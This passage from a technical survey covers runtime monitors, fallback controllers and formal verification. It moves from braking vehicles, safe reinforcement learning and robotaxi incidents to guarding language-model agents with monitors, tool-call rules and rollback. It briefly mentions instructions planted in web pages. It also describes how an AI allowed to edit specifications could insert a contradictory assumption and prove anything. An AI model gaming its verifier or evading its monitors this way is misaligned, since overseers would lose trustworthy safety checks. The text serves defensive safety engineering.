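v − 5t ≤ v⁺ ≤ v − 4t,  d⁺ = d − ½(v + v⁺)t  and  0 ≤ t ≤ 0.1.

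A practical monitor also needs a tolerance for measurement errors, or it will raise an alarm at almost every check.

To derive such a test, ModelPlex starts from the claim that some run of the model leads from the earlier state to the later one. The "some run" operator can be dangerous in a safety claim, but it is appropriate here because a single matching run is enough to show that the model allows the observed change. Before deployment, a theorem prover simplifies the claim to arithmetic. The arithmetic may be stricter than the original claim, which causes false alarms, but it never accepts a change that the model rules out.

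Monitoring the invariant set instead of the assumptions is not enough, because once the state has left the set, the proof no longer guarantees that the fallback can save the vehicle.

When the model monitor detects a violation, the system is still safe at that moment if the prediction monitor approved the last action and the deviation was within the stated amount. The fail-safe action then starts, but Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee safety from there only if the deviation stays bounded. Without a bound, the fail-safe action is only the earliest possible attempt to limit the damage.

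In the weak-brakes example, if the model's braking deceleration is 5 m/s² and the prediction monitor has no tolerance, the fault goes undetected until the vehicle brakes. After one period of braking from 40 m, its speed is 19.6 m/s instead of 19.5, and the model monitor raises an alarm. The vehicle is then 38 m from the wall and needs 48 m to stop. A prediction monitor that allows for 4 m/s² would have triggered the fallback at about 50 m, the same margin as before. The guarantee after a violation is therefore a guarantee about a second, looser model. A vehicle can also test its brakes with a hard stop while it still has plenty of room, although the brakes may weaken afterwards.

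The monitors must run as ordinary code, and translating them by hand can introduce mistakes. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) produce the controller and its monitors through a chain of machine-checked proofs, so safety depends only on whether the physical model is faithful. They tested the resulting code on commodity robot hardware.

### Justified speculative control

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses these monitors to restrict a controller while it learns. As long as the model monitor is satisfied, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor allows. If the model monitor is violated, the learner may choose any action, because the restriction was based on a model that has just proved wrong. Fulton and Platzer call this justified speculative control.

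Their theorem guarantees that every state the system reaches is safe if the model is accurate, but it guarantees nothing after the model monitor fails. ModelPlex responds to the same failure with the fail-safe action. This seems better for the braking vehicle, because braking is still the best way to avoid a wall, even with brakes that are 20 per cent too weak, and a free choice of action would allow the vehicle to accelerate.

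The experiments used a simulated car that had to follow another without hitting it or losing it. After 100,000 training steps, Fulton and Platzer tested the learned policies from 12,848 starting states. In the second pair of rows, the simulator reduced the gap between the cars by 2 units at random in 5 per cent of steps, a disturbance the model did not allow for.

| Simulation | Learner | Crashes | Loses the lead car | Keeps pace |
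|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Without | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Random jumps | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Random jumps | Without | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented nearly all crashes even when the model was wrong, but the policy lost the lead car from 96 per cent of the starting states. A car that falls far behind has plenty of room for a jump of 2 units, which probably explains much of the low crash rate.

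Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the learner for returning to states that fit the model. The number of crashing states fell from 41 to 34 with jumps in half of all steps, and from 3 to 2 with jumps in 5 per cent of steps. The second difference is too small to mean much.

### Several candidate models

Engineers who don't know which model is right may still be able to list the plausible ones. Fulton and Platzer, in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), start with a set of models, each with its own proof, and allow only actions that are safe under every model in the set. The program removes a model when an observation contradicts it. The system is safe throughout if one of the original models is accurate.

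For the braking vehicle, the candidates could be braking rates of 3, 4 and 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the vehicle must at first stay at least 66.7 m from the wall, the stopping distance with the weakest brakes. A hard stop at 4 m/s² rules out the other two candidates and reduces the required distance to 50 m. The program can run more of these tests by giving priority to safe actions whose results would differ between models. If every state offers a safe action that distinguishes each wrong model from the right one, the program eventually eliminates all the wrong models with probability 1.

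In a version of the car-following problem, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, compared with 204 for justified speculative control, and earned more reward. However, the factor was constant within each episode, so the experiment did not test conditions that change during a drive. A vehicle that rules out icy roads while driving on dry ones would no longer have the right model when it reached an icy bridge.

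The algorithm also stops restricting actions if it removes every candidate model. If the brakes actually deliver 4.5 m/s², for example, a hard stop removes all three. The program allows any action that is safe under all the remaining models, and when none remain, every action meets that condition. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that at least one candidate is accurate, but an engineer should add a rule that calls the fallback when the set is empty.

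### Proofs with parameters learned in operation

A list of candidates is awkward for a quantity that can take any value in a range. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead proves safety once for a shield that contains bounds on the unknown quantities. The bounds start loose and tighten as measurements come in. The proof must show that tightening the bounds never makes a safe state unsafe, so new measurements cannot invalidate the safety guarantee.

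Suppose engineers know only that the vehicle's brakes deliver at least 3 m/s² of deceleration, and that each measurement of full braking has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². After 100 independent measurements with a mean of 4.15 m/s², they can raise the lower bound to about 4.0 m/s², with a one in a thousand risk that the true value is lower. The required gap at 20 m/s then falls from 66.7 m to 50 m.

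Each such inference uses part of a fixed safety budget ε, and the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The learner can choose when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must choose without access to their values, because otherwise it could pick the most favourable ones and get a bound that is too optimistic. For the same reason, it may not reuse measurements in later inferences.

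The method can also handle a quantity that varies from place to place, such as the slope of a railway track. The engineer must supply a limit on how quickly the slope can change, and the bound loosens as the train moves away from the last measurement. In the braking calculation above, the unknown is assumed to be constant, so if the brakes fade, the bound from the old measurements no longer holds.

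The table gives average returns, a measure of performance, from simulations. The fixed shield is the same shield without learning.

| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Training crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
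| Robot that must find a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed any crashes, and shielding added at most 15 per cent to the computing time during training. With the fixed shield, the robot could not learn to cross the river because it never found out where the bridge was. The adaptive shield recovered most of the performance that the fixed one lost. The absence of crashes is little evidence for the proof's assumptions, because the simulators were built to satisfy them.

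One formula in the paper has an error that would matter to anyone who copied it. An introductory example covers a train whose actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown. The shield predicts the next state using the upper bound on θ. This is cautious when the train accelerates, but when it brakes, u is negative, so the upper bound assumes the strongest braking.

Suppose θ is 1 with an upper bound of 2, φ is known to be 0, and full braking gives 5 m/s². At 20 m/s and 40 m from the limit, the formula accepts a command to brake at 2.5 m/s², because with the upper bound on θ it predicts 5 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the train is 38 m from the limit and needs 39 m to stop under full braking. The shield should use the lower bound on θ for braking commands. The four case studies use other formulas, so this error doesn't affect the results in the table.

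### Faulty perception

The methods above assume that the measured state is roughly right. A driverless car often gets its state from a neural network, which may miss an obstacle. An earlier design called Perception Simplex adds a conventional detector that uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. This detector is certain to find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Engineers can then calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop for such an obstacle.

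The conventional detector doesn't locate lanes, so the car may brake for something parked in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use lane markings found by the unverified network, but only if neither the lane detector nor the obstacle detector depends on the other's output. The paper also assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that all obstacles are stationary.

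They tested the design in a driving simulator, with ten runs per entry, after making the network miss an obstacle.

| Controller | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Neither guarded car completed its route when the obstacle was in its lane, because the car stopped and the run ended. In a second simulator, the safety layer could send information about the obstacle to the route planner, and the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

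Synergistic Simplex improves performance but adds a safety risk. Relying on lane detection introduces new failure modes according to Bansal and colleagues' own formulas, although they write that it does not. Suppose that a lane error alone causes an accident 10 per cent of the time, that a missed obstacle always causes one if nothing intervenes, and that a lane error always misleads the safety layer. If the network gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong, the accident risk is 10 per cent with Perception Simplex and 100 per cent with Synergistic Simplex.

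The theorem is still correct because it covers only cases in which lane detection works. But in the experiments, one network detects both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or dirt could make it misjudge the lane and miss an obstacle at the same time. The experiments did not include lane errors, and a reviewer should ask how often they coincide with missed obstacles.

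### Fallbacks in service

The F-16's ground-collision system, introduced in autumn 2014, rests on unusually favourable assumptions. The ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and an aircraft flying level or climbing away from it is usually safe. Hobbs and colleagues report that in the May 2016 rescue, the instructor called over the radio three times, and the cockpit warned "altitude" and then "pull up". Those calls and warnings required a conscious pilot to respond, but the automatic recovery did not. The position estimate, the terrain data and the aircraft's ability to pull up were all good enough that day. One rescue shows that the assumptions can hold in service, but it isn't enough to estimate how often they fail.

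In *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance* (2023), Genin, Dietrich and colleagues adapted a formally verified aircraft controller into a watchdog for a car. The watchdog allows for uncertainty in the motion of both the car and the obstacles, and takes over when only a few actions can still avoid a collision. They tested it in simulation and on a one-fifth-scale vehicle, and report that it significantly reduced collisions in demanding simulations. Because the proof rules out collisions while its premises hold, any that remained must have involved a false premise, a start outside the recoverable set or a mistake in the implementation. The one-fifth-scale tests did not cover the brakes, tyres and sensors of a full-size car.

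The Cruise accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involved a false premise about the target state. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall report to the US road-safety regulator, the software had classified the crash as a side impact, and its response to a side impact was to pull over.

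State estimation also failed. A technical review that Cruise commissioned from the consultancy Exponent found that the woman's legs were visible to a side camera, but the software did not keep track of her. A proof that the car always reaches the roadside safely would not have helped if the proof's model of the state had no variable for a person under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software to keep them stationary after such a crash. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below even once every 10 million miles would take about 30 million miles without such an event.

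Staying put can also be the wrong response. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic. The company blamed a music festival that had overloaded the mobile network its staff used to assist the cars. In December 2025, a power cut turned off many of the city's traffic lights, and Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions. Waymo said that its cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that a surge of these requests had caused delays.

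The cars stopped without hitting anything, so closure held in the narrow sense. The false premises were that a stopped car is harmless and that help will arrive soon. A test with one car would not have exposed the second, because help is delayed only when many cars need it at the same time.

Including such hazards in the proof can change which assumptions are cautious. Suppose a railway crossing lies between 12 and 18 m from the wall in the braking example. With brakes that deliver exactly 5 m/s², a vehicle at 20 m/s would stop on the crossing if the fallback took over between 52 and 58 m from the wall. If the brakes may deliver anything from 4 to 5 m/s², the vehicle could stop there after a takeover anywhere between 52 and 68 m from the wall. Assuming the weakest brakes is no longer cautious, because stronger brakes might stop the vehicle on the crossing.

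A fallback that always brakes at once cannot guarantee that a vehicle crossing railway tracks won't stop on them, because at any speed there is a stretch of road from which braking would leave it on the crossing. The fallback must also be able to keep going until the vehicle is clear, so it needs a map and a proof for both braking and continuing.

### What aviation guidance requires

Engineers who want to use this architecture on an uncrewed aircraft can follow *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), which the standards body ASTM published in 2021 and still listed as active in March 2026. The learned controller needs no conventional assurance, but everything that guards it does, including the fallback, the monitor, the switch and an "input manager" that checks incoming data. A safety assessment of the aircraft determines how strong the evidence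 for these parts must be.

The standard covers several of the premises in the table at the start of this section:

- **State estimation.** The monitor and fallback may not use unassured data directly. The input manager first has to check, among other things, whether independent measurements agree with each other. For example, if the braking vehicle's speed sensor shows 20 m/s but the measured gap shrinks by only 1 m in 0.1 s, one of the two is wrong.
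- **Safety limits.** Engineers define the limits in advance and derive an earlier threshold at which the fallback takes over. If the aircraft crosses the limits themselves, the whole guarded system has failed, whatever the learned controller did.
- **Coverage.** Engineers compare all the conditions in which the aircraft might operate with those that both the monitor and the fallback can handle. This is the question of whether the system always stays in the recoverable set.
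- **Timing.** An appendix gives an example of how to set requirements for delays.

Synergistic Simplex sends a network's lane markings straight to the monitor, which these rules would not allow. The ASTM standard does let engineers update the learned controller after certification with little repeated work. It doesn't cover the integration of hardware and software, which engineers have to assess separately. To certify an aircraft, the designer also has to turn the standard into specific requirements for that aircraft, then verify and validate them. When ASTM wrote the standard, no aviation authority had accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such components.

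Under NPR 7150.2D, NASA's 2022 software engineering requirements for its own projects, safety-critical software must check its inputs and outputs, respond to abnormal conditions in time to prevent a hazard, and be able to put the system into a safe state. These rules address state estimation, timing and the target state, but the project still has to show that its chosen state is safe.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) emphasizes the learned component itself more. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that the training data cover those conditions, and monitor whether the network stays within them in service. If the evidence for the network is insufficient, developers can add a monitor and a conventional backup. The concept paper is not binding, and in November 2025 the agency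 proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

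## Applying the method to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by calling tools, such as functions that send an email, edit a file or pay a bill. The language model corresponds to the learned controller, and each tool call is an action. The other terms are harder to transfer because no equation of motion describes how a shop, a bank and an inbox will respond.

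| Term | Braking vehicle | Agent that shops and pays for a user |
|---|---|---|
| State | Gap and speed | Balances, orders, permissions, messages already sent, requests still pending |
| Action | Acceleration | A tool call with its arguments |
| Model | Equations of motion | A contract for each tool: what a call requires and what it changes |
| Disturbances | Wet road | Failed requests, other users, instructions an attacker has planted in a web page |
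| Safe set | Gap above zero | For example, a balance above the user's monthly living costs |
| Fallback | Brake | Cancel, refund, restore a backup, or finish the task another way |

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026), the source of the living-costs example, defines safety by what happens in the world instead of by the agent's words. But the agent sees only text about the state, and different states can produce the same text. If a shop's page shows a total of $48 and leaves out a $5 delivery charge, a monitor that reads the page can't tell that the order exceeds a $50 budget. A cautious monitor would require every state consistent with the text to be safe. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge this but treat the text as identifying a single state, to keep the presentation simple.

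### When refusing to act is unsafe

Most guardrails for language models classify outputs as harmful or harmless and block the harmful ones. Refusal is then the fallback, and like any fallback, it has a recoverable set. If the agent only answers questions, that set includes nearly every state, because nothing more happens when the agent stays silent. If the agent controls a vehicle facing a wall, the set includes only the states in which the vehicle is already standing still. Refusal can also be unsafe in digital tasks, as when an agent cancels a user's old insurance policy and then refuses to buy the new one, leaving the user uninsured.

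### A learned monitor with a learned fallback

Pandya and colleagues' ReGuard trains a monitor and a fallback together. It uses a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the budget minus the cart total, that is negative in unsafe states. For each proposed action, ReGuard estimates the lowest margin the system will reach if the fallback then acts to keep the margin as high as possible. If the estimate is positive, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback takes the action with the highest estimate. This estimate is the value function of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, with states described in text instead of coordinates. A language model with a billion parameters learns it by trial and error in a simulator.

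In the first of three simulated domains, the agent reads a description of the road and steers a car past obstacles at constant speed. The table shows how well several policies drove on their own.

| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with access to the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
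| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard did well for a small model that saw only text, although the general-purpose models in the comparison are now old. Its monitor was less reliable, flagging only 56 per cent of the actions after which ReGuard's own fallback failed. The monitor therefore overestimated the recoverable set, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

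The team also used ReGuard to guard three other language models and compared it with a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. That monitor had the lowest failure rate because it ended the simulation when it predicted a crash, which isn't possible with a real car, and it didn't help the agents reach the goal more often. Adding a good recovery policy made little difference because the monitor predicted crashes too late for any policy to recover.

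The second domain is an online shop, where the agent may remove five items from a cart and must bring the total below $50. One cart held seven items, priced at $23.95, $14.47, $34.00, $68.50, $209.99, $101.99 and $16.99. An unguarded Llama model removed the $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47 items first. The third removal made failure certain, because removing the two most expensive remaining items would still leave a total of $50.99. Any other third removal would have left a way to succeed. The total fell at every step, including the one that made failure certain, so it was a poor measure of progress. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the unguarded Llama models succeeded with four or five, but eight carts are too few to conclude much from the difference.

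In the third domain, the guardrail gives spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. When ReGuard intervened only in danger, the share of safe arrivals rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, the share rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. The researchers told ReGuard which way to steer, so this experiment mainly tested whether it could persuade the driver.

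None of these results is a proof. Even an exact solution of the training equation can approve a fatal action, because the equation discounts the future:

Q = (1 − γ)ℓ + γ · min(ℓ, Q′).

Here ℓ is the margin after the action, Q′ is the best value available at the next step, and γ is slightly less than 1. Suppose an action leaves a margin of 10 but makes a crash unavoidable one step later, with a margin of −1 from then on. With γ = 0.9, Q is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the monitor approves the action. With γ = 0.99, Q is 0.1 − 0.99 = −0.89, so the monitor rejects it. The trained network only approximates this solution, and nobody has bounded its error over all the texts it might be given. The method also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which Pandya and colleagues say is still missing for many agent tasks.

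### Formal rules on tool calls

Other systems check each tool call against written rules, so they don't have to predict the call's distant consequences. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a program that enforces rules such as "before opening an order, identify the user who owns it". Agent-C records every call and its result. A constraint solver tests whether the proposed call would break a rule, and if so, the language model has to propose another. On customer-service tasks, the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent, and the share of tasks it completed within the rules rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent.

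*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also checks a plan before the agent acts. A language model writes the plan as a graph of steps with conditions on the branches. The verifier Dafny then has to prove that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan never gets stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. For example, Dafny rejects a plan that cancels a flight booking without first checking whether the customer has already flown. The agent may still depart from a verified plan, so a monitor also checks each call at run time.

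The proof that a plan never gets stuck is weaker than a proof of convergence. It shows that some next step is always available, but a plan that loops forever could pass this check. A plan may also end by declining the request. Proving that a plan finishes would require a ranking function.

With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88.0 per cent of airline tasks and 90.4 per cent of retail tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0 and 46.5 per cent for the best alternatives. In a test with a smaller model, plan verification alone left 12 violations in 50 tasks, and adding the monitor eliminated them. The verified plan seems to help mainly by showing the agent what to do after the monitor blocks a call. According to *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), checks can also raise success by stopping the agent from corrupting data in ways that make the task impossible to finish.

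The zero violations follow largely from the design, because He and colleagues counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforced. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

Permissions that the agent uses up need a different kind of proof. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the program searches these permissions in that order. An engineer then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission. It can then delete A a second time, which was forbidden before the change, but can no longer delete B, which was allowed. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) proves conditions under which a revision keeps every legitimate sequence of calls. In a test with 51 revisions, its checks approved all 21 that did so and none of the other 30.

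| System | What it establishes | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Every call that runs keeps the history within the rules | The rules and the tool states it reads |
| Soteria | Every path through a fully verified plan obeys the rules, and the monitor blocks violations outside the plan | The rules and the tool contracts |
| Agenra | A certified revision keeps every legitimate sequence of calls | The translation layer, identical tool results before and after the revision, and one call at a time |

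None of these results shows that the rules prevent harm. Agenra's checks, for instance, approve a revision that lets an agent send a report twice, because they test whether the revision preserves legitimate tasks, not whether it is safe.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that a gate of this kind, if it must decide before each irreversible action and may not disturb a compliant run, can enforce exactly the safety properties whose violations it can recognise from the calls so far. It can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", for example. If the gate allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, and if the gate blocks the payment, it disturbs an agent that would have confirmed. As with returning to the safer set, a fallback that can always send the confirmation itself can enforce a stricter rule that sets a deadline for confirmation.

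Many rules also depend on meaning, such as a ban on emailing private information to strangers. A fallible judge then has to decide what is private, and Ray shows that the quality of the judge's information limits how far it can reduce missed violations without blocking more harmless calls. Even rules that a program can check exactly may be too crude. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), the generic rules in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) raised alarms on 29.3 per cent of harmless runs.

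### Undoing a half-finished payment

Blocking a bad call leaves the effects of earlier calls in place, so an agent often needs a fallback that can undo them. Suppose an agent buys a £500 machine in four steps. It reserves the machine, moves £500 from savings to the current account, sends the money by an irreversible transfer, and emails the delivery address to the seller. If something goes wrong before the transfer, the fallback undoes the completed steps in reverse order. The fallback's ranking function is the number of steps left to undo.

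| Last completed step | Steps left to undo | Steps left to finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
| Reserve the machine | 1 | 3 |
| Move the money | 2 | 2 |
| Send the transfer | no rank | 1 |
| Email the address | no rank | 0 |

After the transfer, the agent can no longer return to the starting state, so the first measure stops working. The fallback then needs a second target, a completed purchase, and a measure that counts the steps left to reach it. Before allowing the transfer, the switching rule therefore has to check that the fallback can complete the purchase after the transfer. If the seller's email address might be wrong, the check can't guarantee this. Sending the delivery address before paying would be better, since revealing an address for an abandoned order does less harm than losing £500.

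The agent may also not know which row of the table applies. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that an error message from a remote server doesn't prove that the action failed. If the agent repeats the transfer, it may pay £1,000. If it cancels the reservation, it may lose £500 and have no machine. Repeating the request is safe if the bank accepts an idempotency key, an identifier the bank uses to avoid carrying out the same request twice. The agent can't add this protection itself, because the bank has to keep a record of the keys. Agenra counts a failed attempt as used, which prevents a second payment but may leave the seller unpaid.

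Undoing a step can fail too. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.9, undoing two steps takes 2.2 attempts on average. But if the seller's cancellation period has ended, retrying won't help. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns against asking a language model to choose the undo action, because the model may invent one. Engineers should specify the undo action for each tool in advance and treat a tool without one as irreversible.

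*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) avoids many of these problems by delaying irreversible actions. In its holiday-booking example, the program makes the reservations immediately but sends the confirmation email only after everything else has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, the program cancels the reservations and discards the email. In tests, it sent all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. With failures deliberately injected into 30 per cent of calls, it completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly. Restoring a saved checkpoint did about as well, with 16, but it cannot undo an email that has already been sent.

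Atomix depends on engineers classifying each action correctly. It also cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. In the purchase above, the transfer might go through and the email then fail, no matter how long the program has delayed both.

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove a safety guarantee for agents that repair cloud services. They measure the severity of a service's problems as a weighted sum of alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity. The agent tries a repair of at most 20 commands, keeps it if severity is no higher afterwards, and otherwise undoes it. By induction, severity between repairs never exceeds its starting level, provided that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly and no other agent makes changes at the same time.

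Chen and colleagues describe this as steady improvement, but the rule also accepts repairs that change nothing, so the proof doesn't show that the service ever recovers. Severity can also rise during a repair. In one of their examples, a faulty update raises it from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. The proof leaves out these intermediate states because other agents don't see them, even though customers do. The method still seems useful in practice, since Chen and colleagues report at least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier agents.

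Few agents have any such fallback. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and ARIA's programme

The systems above cover particular tools and rules. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general framework with three parts: a world model that describes how an AI's actions affect the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

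The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to demonstrate this approach. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original programme thesis, calls the workflow a gatekeeper. AI systems help experts write the world model and the specification, and people audit both. Another AI searches for a proof, and a small verified program checks it. The controller goes into service only if the proof shows that the risk is below an agreed limit under every set of starting conditions in the model.

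Dalrymple names the black-box Simplex architecture, which checks the backup controller at run time, as one way to get such a proof. The main AI could then stay unverified, but engineers would still need a world model good enough to simulate the backup.

The thesis also gives an illustrative specification, which allows the AI at most a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This formula has the same weakness as refusal. A car controller that never brakes behaves the same as one that does nothing, so it satisfies the formula. This shows that a reasonable-looking specification can easily permit a disaster.

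In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". The agency then dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that AI advanced faster than the programme projected, and that this disproved its assumption that the public might never get open access to AI with dangerous uses.

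The revised thesis in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) also gives the political reason that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The programme now builds tools for AI-assisted modelling and verification, and ARIA has given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. None of the reasons given is a failed test of the gatekeeper, but without the planned round of physical applications, the programme is also less likely to show that the gatekeeper works at scale. Ammann still lists systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup among the possible applications.

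### Objections to world models and specifications

One objection is that nobody can write a complete enough model of the real world. Dalrymple quotes Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that the world's complexity is endless and that researchers shouldn't try to build it into AI by hand. The reply is that people can instead design a general modelling language, which AI systems use to draft models of particular domains for experts to check. Where nobody knows a probability, the model can use a range, as the braking proof does for brakes that deliver between 4 and 5 m/s² of deceleration.

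The programme also limited its original applications to domains in which scientists already understood the system and small measurement errors didn't ruin predictions. This reply is persuasive for a power grid but much weaker for an assistant with access to email and the web, because nobody has a reliable model of how a stranger will react to a message.

Other sceptics doubt that anyone can specify safety formally, or agree on how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple proposed building tools for domain experts and letting the people affected deliberate about the limits. Ammann treats both as open problems, including how to combine conflicting preferences. Narrow rules avoid much of the difficulty. "Refund only to the original payment method or a gift card" is easy to formalise and prevents one kind of fraud, whereas "do no harm" would need a definition of harm for every case the agent might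 meet.

Run-time monitoring partly answers both objections. Soteria, for example, stops when a tool's result contradicts its contract. This catches some false models, but only after the tool has run, which is too late if the false assumption concerned an irreversible payment.

### What AI-written proofs change

A proof checker accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones regardless of who wrote them, so an untrusted AI can search for proofs without weakening the guarantee. This matters because writing proofs has long taken too much work for verification to be used beyond small systems. The approach is already practical for agents. In one test with Soteria, a language model produced a plan that passed verification in 65 of 68 cases, with up to eight retries.

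When proofs take less effort, it is also easier to test their assumptions. For the braking vehicle, an AI could redo the proof for every plausible brake strength, although someone would still have to measure the actual strength. It could also remove one assumption at a time to find out which ones matter, or repeat the proof every time an engineer changes the code.

Ammann writes that as proof search grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". For example, if a tool contract states only that a payment returns a confirmation number, an AI can prove that the agent always gets a number, but not that the seller gets the money. ARIA argues that an AI will find a proof checker harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. That is true only while the theorem stays fixed. If the AI may also edit the contracts, it can add a contradictory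 assumption and then prove anything. Soteria's check for unreachable steps would catch many such contradictions, but not a false contract that is consistent.

People therefore have to review the specification and the model separately from the proof. For Soteria, this review took a few hours for each set of tasks, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the generated formulas. The three sets contained only 24, 33 and 41 formulas, yet He and colleagues later found mistakes in them.
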